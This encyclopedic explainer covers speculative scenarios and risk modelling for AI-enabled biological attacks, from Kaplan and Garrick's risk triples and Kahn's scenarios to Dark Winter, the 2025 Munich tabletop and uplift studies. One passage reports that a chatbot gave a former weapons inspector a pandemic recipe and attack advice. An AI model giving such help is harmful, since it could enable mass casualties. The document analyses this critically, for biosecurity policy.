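# Speculative scenarios in threat modelling for AI-enabled catastrophe

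## What are scenarios, threat models and risk estimates?

In the study of catastrophic risk, a speculative scenario is an invented account of how a disaster might happen. Governments, research institutes and artificial intelligence (AI) companies write these scenarios because the events that worry them most have few or no precedents. For example, they cannot count past cases to work out how often terrorists will start a pandemic with the help of AI. People use scenarios in place of past cases to look for weak points in public defences, rehearse responses, argue for laws or budgets, and decide when an AI model needs stronger safeguards.

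Much confusion in this field comes from treating a story as a risk estimate. A vivid account of an engineered plague, even one that ends with a death toll, is not by itself a finding about risk, though it can look like one.

### One story in four forms

Take a fictional case of two sentences. *An extremist group with one trained biologist uses an AI chatbot to help it produce a contagious pathogen, and releases the pathogen in a large city. Doctors recognise the outbreak only after travellers have carried it abroad.*

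A **scenario** is a sequence of events that leads from a starting condition to an outcome, with no probability attached. A reader can call it implausible or inconsistent, but it would not be refuted if the events didn't happen next year.

A **threat model** organises the same material by stating who might cause the harm (for example, a small group with one specialist), by what route, against what target, and which barriers stand in the way. For a biological threat, the route has five broad stages. Somebody must want to cause mass harm (intent), have the people, knowledge, money and materials to do it (capability), make the agent (production), and expose people to it (release). The disease must then pass from person to person (spread). The attempt can fail at any stage, and defenders can act at each one. Police work on intent, suppliers of biological materials work on capability, and hospitals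 and health agencies work on spread.

A **risk model** is a threat model with quantities attached. As an invented example, suppose that one such group makes a serious attempt every ten years, and that one attempt in a hundred results in a release. The model then gives about one release per thousand years. Analysts would also have to estimate how many people each release would kill. They often lay out the stages as a branching tree before they put numbers on them.

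A **forecast** gives the probability of a stated event by a stated date, for example a 1 per cent chance of such a release within ten years. That figure follows from the risk model above, but a forecaster could also offer it on judgement alone, without naming a group or a route.

The terms overlap in practice. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building and risk estimation together, and treats threat modelling as the branch of it that deals with an adversary who intends harm. AI developers publish scores for how well their models answer difficult questions in biology or computer security, and readers often take a high score to mean a high risk. The paper objects to this and treats such a score as an input to a risk model. The score does not measure harm or likelihood, and it leaves out who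 would use the AI model, against whom and how.

### Risk as a set of triples

The definition behind most of this vocabulary comes from engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), written during a period of public dispute over nuclear reactors, proposed that asking about a risk means asking three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be if it happened.

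One answer to all three makes a triple: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives an example of one line in a risk analysis: a fire or explosion that has a likelihood of 0.01 per cent and would cost $100,000, injure two people and embarrass the company. A full analysis has many such lines.

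A risk estimate therefore needs scenarios, because without *s*, *p* is not the probability of anything in particular. Two analysts who agree about every scenario they both list may still report different risks, because one of them listed routes to disaster that the other left out. Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the same set without the probabilities, leaving pairs of scenario and consequence. By that definition, the plague story describes a hazard, because it gives a scenario and a death toll but no probability.

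They also reject the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence, and say instead that it is probability *and* consequence. A small table with invented figures shows the difference.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Deaths | Probability of an event at least this bad | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, no onward spread | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.001101 | 0.01 |
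| Outbreak contained in one country | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.000101 | 0.1 |
| Pandemic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 1.11 deaths a year, which engineers call the expected value. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page, gives this as the narrower of two definitions of risk in use, the other being Kaplan and Garrick's. Some piece of farm machinery might well kill one person a year too, but a government would be foolish to treat the two problems alike, since the pathogen kills nobody in nearly every year and a million people in a very rare one. Almost all of the expected value also comes from the bottom row, which is the one people know least about. Kaplan and Garrick therefore keep the fourth column, plot it against the damage and call the result the risk curve. They add that one curve is not enough, because the analyst is unsure where it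 lies and ought to show a family of them.

Kaplan and Garrick explain what a probability of one in a million can mean for something that has never happened by separating two ideas that are both called probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined. They reserve the word "probability" for a degree of confidence, which they tie to frequency with the example of a lottery basket. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being exactly as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. This definition makes the meaning of an estimate clear, but the estimate can still be wrong.

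Critics of a well-known American study of reactor safety raised a harder objection. The list of possible failures is endless, so any analysis leaves some out, and the danger may lie in one that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the list is endless, but they reject the critics' conclusion because the same is true of every alternative to a reactor. They propose adding a category called "other" for the unlisted scenarios and estimating its probability. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in this category has happened yet, since anything that had would be listed separately. This is some evidence of a low probability for a technology with decades of operation, but very little for a newly released AI system.

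### Kahn at RAND

Strategists took the word "scenario" from the film business. According to Mechanical Dolphin's blog essay *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), it was a slightly outdated Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed film, and the screenwriter Leo Rosten introduced it to his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute.

Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst of nuclear war, turned scenario writing into a method. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union in the 1950s, which persuaded the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn insisted that these paths were hypothetical and gave them no probabilities. A decade later, the term "scenario" was in routine use. *Political-Military Scenarios* (DeWeerd,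 1967), a RAND lecture, explains that defence planners mostly used it to mean the political and military events that lead up to a crisis, which served as a backdrop for war games and contingency plans.

Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* explains the method's purpose. Scenarios force analysts to deal with details they could avoid in abstract discussion, and show how political, military and psychological factors interact. They also serve as "artificial 'case histories'" where real cases are scarce. This use matters most for AI and pandemics. *The Use of Scenarios* acknowledges that scenarios may not help with possibilities they leave out. It also addresses the objection that invented crises can be so unrealistic that they mislead, replying that nobody uses scenarios to predict and that critics should object to bad scenarios rather than to the method. This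 reply holds only if the audience also avoids treating scenarios as predictions, and an official who has just heard a frightening briefing may treat them that way.

Around 1970, according to Millett, business planners at General Electric and Royal Dutch Shell changed the meaning of "scenario" to an alternative future state, regardless of the steps that led there. General Electric's team attached rough probabilities to its scenarios. Shell's team, under Pierre Wack, refused because they thought a number would make a story look like a forecast and lead managers to plan only for the likeliest one. Millett favours using probabilities. He argues that teams don't treat all their scenarios equally anyway, but drift towards those they find interesting or agreeable, and that having to state a probability exposes hidden assumptions. His evidence is a practitioner's experience of more than a hundred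 projects, mostly using a method his employer sold, rather than a test of these claims.

Catastrophe modelling inherits both habits. Kahn left the *p* blank on purpose; Kaplan and Garrick cannot do without it.

### Kinds of speculative scenario

What a scenario is for decides what counts as a fault in it.

A **novel** has to keep its readers interested, so its author picks the most dramatic turn at each step and doesn't have to explain how likely that turn was. Novels are on the list because officials read them.

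An **exercise** scenario is designed to make people respond to a fictional crisis. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator reveals the crisis in stages, and the participants, often the officials who would handle a real one, say what they would do. The designers want the participants to face hard choices, so they may stipulate that the attack has succeeded. The exercise can expose a gap in the response, but it gives no information about how likely the attack was.

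A **dated future history** narrates the coming years in order, as if written by someone looking back on them. The dates let readers check whether each event happened when the story said it would. They also make the story close to a forecast, whether or not the author wants that.

A **planning placeholder** is a stand-in event of a chosen size that an agency uses to work out how many hospital beds or vaccine doses it needs. The size matters much more than the details of the story, since many different outbreaks need the same beds. *Risk Assessment*, a set of engineering lectures by Haugen and Rausand, distinguishes the worst case, the most damaging event that is physically possible, however unlikely, from the worst *credible* case, the most damaging event that people find reasonable to believe. It also describes the reference scenario, a typical member of a group of likely accidents. A stockpile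 built for one of these would be far too large or too small for another.

An **analyst's vignette** is a short, deliberately bare case for working through an argument, like the two sentences about the extremist group. The analyst usually starts from the outcome and reasons backwards. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* calls this the normative approach, in which the analyst chooses a future to reach or avoid and then asks what could lead to it, even by relatively implausible steps. This is a sound way to find routes to an outcome, but it cannot show that those routes are probable, because the analyst assumed the outcome from the start.

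### Uplift

Analysts call the risk without AI help the baseline. **Uplift** is the increase in a person's chance of success when they use an AI system, compared with existing tools such as a search engine. CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that focusing only on AI can draw effort away from older gaps in biosecurity, which are part of the baseline.

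*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) puts the idea into Kaplan and Garrick's terms. It pairs each scenario without AI with a matching scenario in which the attacker has AI. AI raises the risk if the second scenario is more probable or has a worse consequence, provided that the other factor does not fall by more.

Walsh then applies this to data from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's study, 100 participants wrote answers to five planning tasks, and experts marked the answers for accuracy. Half the participants used only the internet, and the other half also used a chatbot. Walsh treats the marks as probabilities of success and multiplies them across the five tasks. The product is 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. Assuming a notional 100,000 deaths per attack, the expected deaths are 500 without the chatbot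 and 1,700 with it.

The calculation illustrates the method but provides little evidence about the real risk. Walsh acknowledges that a written plan's score is not the probability of carrying it out. OpenAI's team and a RAND team with a similar study had also both found no statistically significant difference in planning ability between people with and without the chatbots of the time. Much of the gap between the two final figures comes from multiplying the steps together. If all five steps had the same success rate, a rate of about 35 per cent would give the lower figure and about 44 per cent the higher, so a moderate gap at each step becomes a more than threefold gap at the end.

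Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, cites an exercise in which chatbots gave students without scientific training worrying information about pandemic pathogens within an hour, but no second group attempted the same task with only a search engine. Sandbrink also raises the possibility that if AI makes a difficult feat *seem* achievable, more groups may attempt it, even if it is as hard as before. A success rate would not capture this increase in attempts.

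### Language models and biological design tools

These scenarios involve two kinds of AI, and Sandbrink's paper is usually cited for the distinction. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on text and answers questions and carries out tasks in language. A biological design tool is trained on biological data and predicts or proposes molecules or sequences, such as new proteins.

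Sandbrink worries that LLMs put existing capabilities within reach of more people, because they explain knowledge to people who lack it, tailor the explanation to the person, and can raise points that a novice would not have known to ask about. He also worries that design tools might one day let skilled users create pathogens worse than anything found in nature. He sets this out in a two-by-two grid, where combining LLMs with design tools puts these more dangerous capabilities within reach of more people. In terms of triples, LLMs mainly affect *p* and design tools mainly affect *x*.

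The distinction between LLMs and biological design tools is not sharp. Sandbrink expects that LLMs further trained on biological data could become the most powerful design tools, and that design tools could also lower barriers if their designs no longer needed laboratory checks. In 2023 he called the risks "still largely speculative". Walsh particularly doubts the ceiling argument, which assumes that AI can reach designs that conventional biological engineering could not. In 2024 he found that assumption largely unproven. He also thinks that a pathogen's properties alone do not determine the death toll, since a more alarming disease may provoke a faster and stronger public response.

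The distinction also matters for regulation, because regulators often use the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that design tools need much less computation than leading LLMs to become highly capable, so a rule written for chatbots could miss them.

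## How have fictional attacks influenced biodefence?

In 1998 the United States government began stockpiling medicines for civilians in case of a biological attack, partly because President Bill Clinton had read a thriller. Officials and campaigners have since used invented attacks to argue for vaccines, budgets and, most recently, controls on AI. Some of these stories clearly changed what governments did, but that doesn't show the stories were right about the danger. A story with bad science can still lead a government to do something useful.

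### The Cobra Event

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in October 1997, a deranged scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. Crowley recounts in a review of the book *Germs* that, at a weekend gathering that year, a molecular biologist urged Clinton to read the novel. Clinton pressed it on colleagues, including Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House. He also had Pentagon officials brief him on whether such an attack was plausible, and their answer did not reassure him.

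On 10 April 1998 Clinton held a meeting on biological warfare. The National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), a captioned photograph, shows him with senior officials and scientists, including the geneticists Craig Venter and Joshua Lederberg. The caption doesn't mention Preston's novel. But the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, whom TIME quotes in a history of the national drug stockpile, wrote that Clinton called the meeting because he had read the book. She added that the experts impressed him so much that he asked them to brief the defence and health departments. In October 1998 he signed a budget with about $51 million for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to stockpile drugs and vaccines. This became the Strategic National Stockpile. A few months later Donna Shalala, the health secretary, opened an article on bioterrorism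 with the novel's plot.

It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the novel. Clinton told the *New York Times* in January 1999 that he had other reasons, including the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. He had also ordered better disease surveillance in 1996, a year before the novel appeared. An ABC-CLIO book that records that order says only that his directives on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction were "perhaps" based on his reading. The novel probably affected the speed of the response more than its direction. In May 1998 the *Washington Post* reported that some officials were surprised at how fast the president and his staff had moved.

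*Science-Fiction Policy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) quoted C. J. Peters of the CDC as saying of the fictional virus, "No way in hell it would work." The molecular biologist Norton Zinder also gave it no chance. The article noted that Aum Shinrikyo had attempted at least nine biological attacks, all of which failed, and argued that the $300 million the administration wanted for biodefence would save more lives if spent on tuberculosis, malaria and measles.

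These are good objections to treating Preston's novel as evidence, though the book did bring a neglected problem to a president's attention. The objections are weaker against the stockpile, because a reserve of medical supplies is useful in many emergencies. The stockpile's first task was to prepare for possible disruption of medical supply chains by the year-2000 computer bug, and it ordered 500 million face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

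### Dark Winter

In June 2001, 12 current and former senior officials spent two days playing the US National Security Council during a fictional smallpox attack. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) explains that the designers wanted to examine the challenges such an attack would pose for senior policymakers. The organisers worked the players' decisions into the story as the exercise went on. *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre in Minnesota, lists the weaknesses the exercise exposed: too little vaccine, too few hospital beds, conflict between federal and state authorities, and leaders who knew little about what a biological attack would do.

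The scenario began with 3,000 infected people and grew towards 3 million infected and a million dead. That growth depended on an assumption that each infected person would infect 10 others. At that rate, with no intervention, 3,000 cases lead to 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million. If each person infected three others instead, 3,000 cases would lead to 9,000, then 27,000, then 81,000. The third round is therefore 37 times as large under the scenario's assumption.

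Epidemiologists objected that smallpox did not spread as the exercise assumed. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, said that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, if any. They were not infectious until they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to leave their beds. He called the exercise's assumption that nobody would effectively isolate the sick "totally unrealistic". In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), who included CDC researchers, assumed three infections per case but noted that past averages were well below that. They also modelled an outbreak that began with 10 infected people, with no intervention and an unlimited supply of people to infect. After 180 days, there were 2,190 cases if each person infected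 1.5 others on average, and 2.2 million if each infected 3.

The number ten had some basis in real outbreaks. According to *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006), an anthropological study, the designers drew their epidemiological premises largely from an outbreak in Yugoslavia in 1972, but ignored the social conditions in which it developed. Some modellers have also accepted a range that includes ten. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* used 6.87, from an earlier estimate of between 4.52 and 10.1. Smallpox occasionally spread widely from a single patient, as in Poland in 1963, when one traveller's illness led to 99 further cases. The historical averages also come from a time when many people had been vaccinated or had survived the disease, whereas most younger people today have no immunity. *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss et al., 2004),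 whose co-authors include two of Dark Winter's analysts, argued that policymakers had given too little thought to a competent attack.

Ten was therefore a defensible figure for a bad case, though a poor average. A bad case suits a rehearsal, but a model meant to inform policy needs more than one value. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*, an account of a group that compared such models, recommends varying the assumptions to see which change the result. Dark Winter gave its audience one story with one death toll, and people soon quoted it as a forecast. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to the exercise several times. Even the critical article in *Scientific American* uses the word "predict" for the exercise's figure of up to a million deaths.

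After Dark Winter, the US government negotiated the purchase of enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, Miller reports in *A Smallpox Shot in the Dark*, and planned to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people in phases. *Scientific American* attributes the vaccination plan partly to mock scenarios and mathematical models. But the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters followed Dark Winter within months, and either could have led to the same purchase. In the foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a US Army War College monograph, Douglas Lovelace writes that those events multiplied existing fears and that Congress then provided almost $30 billion for biodefence in four years "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis". Dark Winter had given officials a vivid picture of a vaccine shortage just before they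 had a reason to spend money on preventing one, but nobody can say how much of the spending it caused.

Resolving the dispute over the transmission rate of ten would not settle how much vaccine was enough, because the size of the attack matters as much as the behaviour of the virus, and epidemiologists cannot supply that figure. Meltzer and colleagues judged 40 million doses adequate for an attack that initially infects 100 people, and found that the number of cases rises in proportion to the number first infected. If their main case began with Dark Winter's 3,000 infections instead, it would produce about 126,000 cases. At the historical median of 2,155 doses per case, the country would need about 270 million doses. This is a crude extrapolation from much smaller outbreaks, but it comes close to one dose for every American even with the lower transmission rate.

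Atlantic Storm, a smallpox exercise for transatlantic leaders in 2005, used a lower transmission rate. It assumed three new infections per case at first, then 0.25 once vaccination and other controls took effect (Center for Health Security, 2022). Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* calls the initial ratio relatively conservative. According to the Carnegie Endowment's review (2006), Milton Leitenberg, who wrote the War College monograph, still thought the exercise grossly misleading about how easily terrorists could prepare and spread the virus, which neither the American nor the Soviet weapons programme had managed in the form the scenario required. A better transmission rate can't answer that objection, because it concerns preparing and releasing the virus, before it passes from person to person. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation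 likewise wants policy to rest on assessments of the political, social and technical obstacles to an attack rather than on the worst case.

### The 2025 Munich exercise

In February 2025, the non-profit NTI brought AI into this kind of exercise with a tabletop at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The 14 participants were senior figures from government, industry and research, with experience in AI, biotechnology, security and public health. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes the story, the discussion and the resulting recommendations.

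The organisers revealed the crisis in three moves. The first is set on 15 July 2026, when the fictional country of Ankovia has detected an unusual viral outbreak. The virus shows signs of genetic engineering and has caused 54,712 cases and 821 deaths in 13 countries. The second move is set four weeks later, when there have been 363,333 cases and 9,715 deaths. Investigators have traced the attack to KILL-9, a well-resourced extremist group with trained microbiologists and virologists, and have confirmed that the group used biological design tools. The last move is set on 14 August 2027. Vaccine distribution has begun, but there have been 856,763,136 cases and 60,206,021 deaths worldwide. The participants now act as members of an international commission and must recommend ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools.

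The consultancy Deloitte built the compartmental epidemic model behind these figures. It divides the population into groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and moves people between them at fixed rates. The modellers took the initial transmission rate, 2.4 new infections per case, from outbreaks of a natural relative of the fictional virus, and used evidence from COVID-19 to assume that masks and distancing would cut it by 40 per cent after 30 days. The team assumed other inputs, whose source is listed in the appendix only as "Scenario", including the share of infected people who become paralysed and need a ventilator (one in ten) and the arrival of a vaccine on day 400.

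Despite its apparent precision, the total of 856,763,136 cases comes from a single set of inputs, and modest changes to them would produce a different outcome. A 40 per cent cut in transmission leaves each case causing 1.44 new ones, so the outbreak grows, whereas a 60 per cent cut would lower that number to 0.96 and the outbreak would shrink. The death toll also depends heavily on a shortage of ventilators, of which the model has about 658,000 worldwide. If every patient who sought treatment had received a ventilator, the model's survival rates would give about 12 million deaths for the same number of cases, instead of 60 million.

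The model begins after travellers have carried the infection around the world. It can therefore help show what an epidemic with these properties would do, but not whether a group like KILL-9 could create one.

Severance and colleagues draw six findings from the discussion.

| Finding | What the discussion contributed |
|---|---|
| The scenario is plausible and worth acting on soon | Participants' judgement, with two past terrorist programmes as precedents |
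| AI is lowering barriers to biological weapons and raising the possible harm | Agreement on the trend, though some participants said that physical materials and hands-on skill remain obstacles |
| Existing security arrangements are not ready, but there are many points at which to intervene | Consensus, with nobody in favour of waiting |
| Developers of biological AI tools can lead on safeguards | Broad agreement, with concern about academic traditions of open sharing |
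| Governments need an official international forum on these risks | Agreement, but little appetite for new formal regimes |
| Controls should not unduly restrict beneficial research | Strong emphasis from participants |

The exercise could not test the first finding, because its designers had written the group's success into the story. The finding rests on the participants' opinion that existing and expected AI tools made the route technically feasible. That opinion has some value, since the participants included biosecurity professionals. But Severance and colleagues report no probabilities for the scenario, and the discussion opened with a realistic news report of an outbreak. This made it a poor setting for judging independently how likely the outbreak was, because people tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story.

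The precedents give mixed support. Participants pointed to Aum Shinrikyo and to al-Qaeda's programme in Afghanistan, both of which Severance and colleagues call "relatively advanced". Leitenberg, reviewing the same two cases, concludes that Aum never obtained virulent strains and apparently couldn't work successfully with the ones it had. He also concludes that al-Qaeda seems not to have obtained pathogens at all or reached the stage of laboratory work. The two groups show that some people want to cause mass harm with disease, but also how far they have fallen short. Participants answered that AI could supply the missing expertise, but a sceptic would want to see that claim tested. Several participants thought that AI would not remove the need for materials, equipment and practical skill, and most agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could make such a virus at present.

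The meaning of "plausible" also changes in the summary written for the public. In the discussion, several participants described the scenario as the kind of event that security professionals take seriously despite its "assumed low probability". The shorter web summary by O'Prey and Teran omits the low probability and gives the main lesson as "a plausible near-term risk". A story can be plausible, in the sense that nothing known rules it out, even if the risk is tiny.

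The exercise was more informative about safeguards, because its designers had not fixed the answer in advance. Participants compared six ways to prevent misuse of biological design tools and favoured managed access, which requires users to show they are legitimate before using the most powerful tools. They also liked incentives, such as making biosecurity a condition of research grants. Most saw value in tools that screen their own outputs for dangerous designs, although one participant said current versions "aren't very good". Some dismissed codes of conduct as security theatre, and the group disagreed about punitive measures. Controls on training data came last, because participants thought too much of the data was already public. They said little about data that is still private or not yet produced, which weakens that objection.

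Severance and colleagues make four recommendations, which do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. They want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund research on safeguards for biological AI. They ask national governments to set up AI safety and security institutes with biology in their remit. They propose that countries develop and share best practices through a global platform, such as NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum. They also want scientists and security agencies to use AI for defence, for instance to detect outbreaks and design vaccines. Most of this would make sense even if an attack like KILL-9's were much less likely than the participants believed, but how much to spend on it and how much research to restrict do depend on the likelihood.

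### Test tubes at the White House

A RAND commentary describes another demonstration, held in Washington in 2023. Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed officials in a building next to the West Wing. He brought a sealed container with a dozen test tubes of ingredients that, "if properly assembled", could cause a deadly pandemic. He said that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe and advice on carrying out an attack.

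The commentary presents the demonstration as a sign of how far AI had lowered the barriers. It notes that policymakers have responded, citing defensive measures proposed in the American AI Action Plan and the priority given to chemical and biological defence in the British defence review of 2025. It doesn't show that the test tubes led to either document. The demonstration is also weak evidence of uplift. Casagrande was already an expert, so his success at getting useful answers reveals little about what a novice could do, and the commentary mentions no comparison group. The phrase "if properly assembled" also skips over production, where Aum Shinrikyo ran into trouble. The sealed box shows a step near the beginning of the process, but it makes a strong impression on officials because it seems to show the end.

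Annie Jacobsen's *Biological War: A Scenario*, published in late July 2026, describes a weaponised pathogen that escapes by accident from a high-security laboratory in Russia. AI plays no part in the story. Jacobsen, a journalist who had earlier written a similar book on nuclear war, told Mother Jones that she wanted to show how easily a scientist could cause a pandemic without AI, which in risk analysis is the baseline risk.

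She said she chose an accident because there are about 3,600 laboratories in the two highest biosafety classes and far fewer terrorist organisations, making an accident "statistically far greater" in likelihood. She may be right, but comparing these counts doesn't give an estimate of either likelihood. An analyst would also need to know how often a laboratory has a serious accident, how many of those laboratories hold anything that could start a pandemic, and how often a terrorist group tries and succeeds.

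It is too early to judge whether Jacobsen's book will affect policy. Liptak's review, *Pathogen induced collapse*, introduces the book with the story of Clinton and *The Cobra Event*. Jacobsen says that diplomats and treaty experts have thanked her for making the subject simple, and that the director of a high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, invited her to answer his staff's questions.

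### Unwanted audiences

Terrorists can also read warnings about biological weapons. In late 2001, reporters described documents from a computer in Kabul that had belonged to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, quotes a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to Atef on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons. He wrote that, despite the danger of these weapons, his side had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent warnings about how simple they were to make. The two men started a programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

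Al-Zawahiri's message is the best evidence that public alarm about biological weapons can encourage the people it warns about, since he was one of them. But he named no novel or exercise in the passage, and the Dark Winter exercise was still two years away. He wrote three months after Clinton told a newspaper that germ warfare kept him awake at night, though nothing connects the two.

Other accounts give different reasons for al-Qaeda's interest. Harmouch (2026) traces it to a long-standing ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which bin Laden called a religious duty. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear programme may have contributed. Leitenberg dates the biological effort to 1997 or 1998, before the message. These explanations are broadly compatible, since a group that already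 wanted to kill on a large scale could have learned from Western warnings which weapon to try. The warnings may also have made that weapon look cheaper and easier than it was.

If so, the writer of a scenario has some influence over the risk it describes. The claim that the weapons were easy to make caught al-Zawahiri's attention, and campaigners have most reason to stress that claim because it alarms officials. Jacobsen stresses it, and Casagrande used test tubes to make the same point. The obvious precaution of leaving technical steps out of a public scenario would not have helped here, because the message mentions no technical secret. A writer who also reports how Aum Shinrikyo failed gives potential attackers less encouragement and officials a more accurate picture, but probably makes a weaker case for a larger budget.

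Event 201 had a different unwanted effect. It led people online to claim that its organisers had predicted or planned the COVID-19 pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation held the tabletop exercise in New York in October 2019, using a scenario in which a fictional coronavirus kills 65 million people. Within three months, a real coronavirus was spreading from China. In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins centre said that the exercise had not been a prediction and that it did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people.

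The coincidence is easy to explain, because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, which made a coronavirus an obvious choice for a pandemic exercise. But the features that make an exercise work for its participants, such as mock news broadcasts, precise death tolls and well-known institutions, also make good material for a conspiracy theory when taken out of context. The Munich exercise also used fictional news videos, and it set its outbreak in the summer of 2026. A real outbreak in those months would have invited the same accusation.

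## How is a story turned into a model of risk?

The organisers of the Munich exercise gave participants an attack, an epidemic and a death toll, but no probabilities. To build a risk model from such a story, an analyst has to decide whether it is the right story to model, divide it into steps that can be given numbers, and work out how to combine those numbers. Most of the tools for this come from nuclear engineering, where they are used to model failures in equipment such as pumps and valves. Terrorists, however, choose what to attack and how, and can change their plans in response to defences. The main dispute about these methods is whether they can adequately model such choices.

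### Choosing the scenarios

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method developed at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The first two steps turn a broad worry into a set of scenarios with defined parts, and the other four supply and combine the numbers. The team has tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, but also intends it for modelling risks from biological weapons.

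Each scenario combines an actor (who attacks), a target (who suffers the harm) and a vector (the type of attack), taken from existing lists where possible. For cyberattacks, the actors fall into five grades, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. The targets are the sectors that the American and British governments count as critical infrastructure, and the vectors come from a study of real incidents. Combining the lists gives 560 scenarios, far too many to model.

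The team then drops implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favours kinds of attack that have been common in the past. From the rest, they choose scenarios in which an LLM could make a difference by improving each attack, allowing many more attacks, or enabling attacks that were impossible before. Cybersecurity experts review their selection.

The Munich story fills one cell of such a grid, in which a well-resourced group with trained scientists attacks the general public with an engineered contagious virus. Other cells hold a lone amateur, a government laboratory, or a pathogen that already exists. An official who has only heard about KILL-9 may not realise that the defences against it could do little against the threats in neighbouring cells. Checks on biological suppliers' customers, for example, would not stop a state that makes its own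 materials.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours familiar scenarios over new ones. They think this is acceptable because they look only 12 months ahead, when new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk. That defence is weaker for biology, because no terrorist group has ever caused a pandemic, and favouring attacks with a track record would exclude most of the scenarios that worry biosecurity specialists. Analysts of cyberattacks can also draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that real hackers use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that biological weapons have no equivalent, and publishing one would create problems of its own. Analysts therefore rely more on judgement when they choose biological scenarios, and a well-known story can easily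 determine their choice.

Jackson and colleagues warn that adding up the risk from selected scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A government can use a lower bound to compare two defences or to show that a danger is serious, but not to show that it is acceptably small.

### Dividing a scenario into steps

According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario includes the threat that starts it, the preconditions, the events in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. Thriller writers tend to describe the beginning and the end in detail but say little about the barriers.

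Murray and colleagues express the risk from one scenario with four quantities:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success

The model separates the number of actors from the number of attempts each one makes because AI could affect them differently. An LLM may lead more people to try and may also let each of them try more often.

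The probability of success is the most complicated of the four, so the team divides it furthest. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, and they show where an attack is most likely to fail. But to divide a step, the analyst has to name particular ways of completing it, and so leaves others out. An expert who is asked only whether a capable state could break into a network can draw on a general sense of how often states manage it, by any method. The team therefore stops dividing a step once an expert could estimate it, or when records show how often it succeeds but not how. It also leaves out steps that would help the attacker but are not necessary, and avoids counting the same cause of failure twice.

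Dividing an attack into steps carelessly can change its estimated chance of success. If an analyst divides an attack into five steps and gives each an 80 per cent chance of success, the estimate for the whole attack is 33 per cent. If the analyst divides the same attack into ten steps and again gives each 80 per cent, the estimate falls to 11 per cent.

### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers draw the steps as tree diagrams. According to Jackson and colleagues, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use these diagrams on a large scale. Kaplan and Garrick were answering critics of that study.

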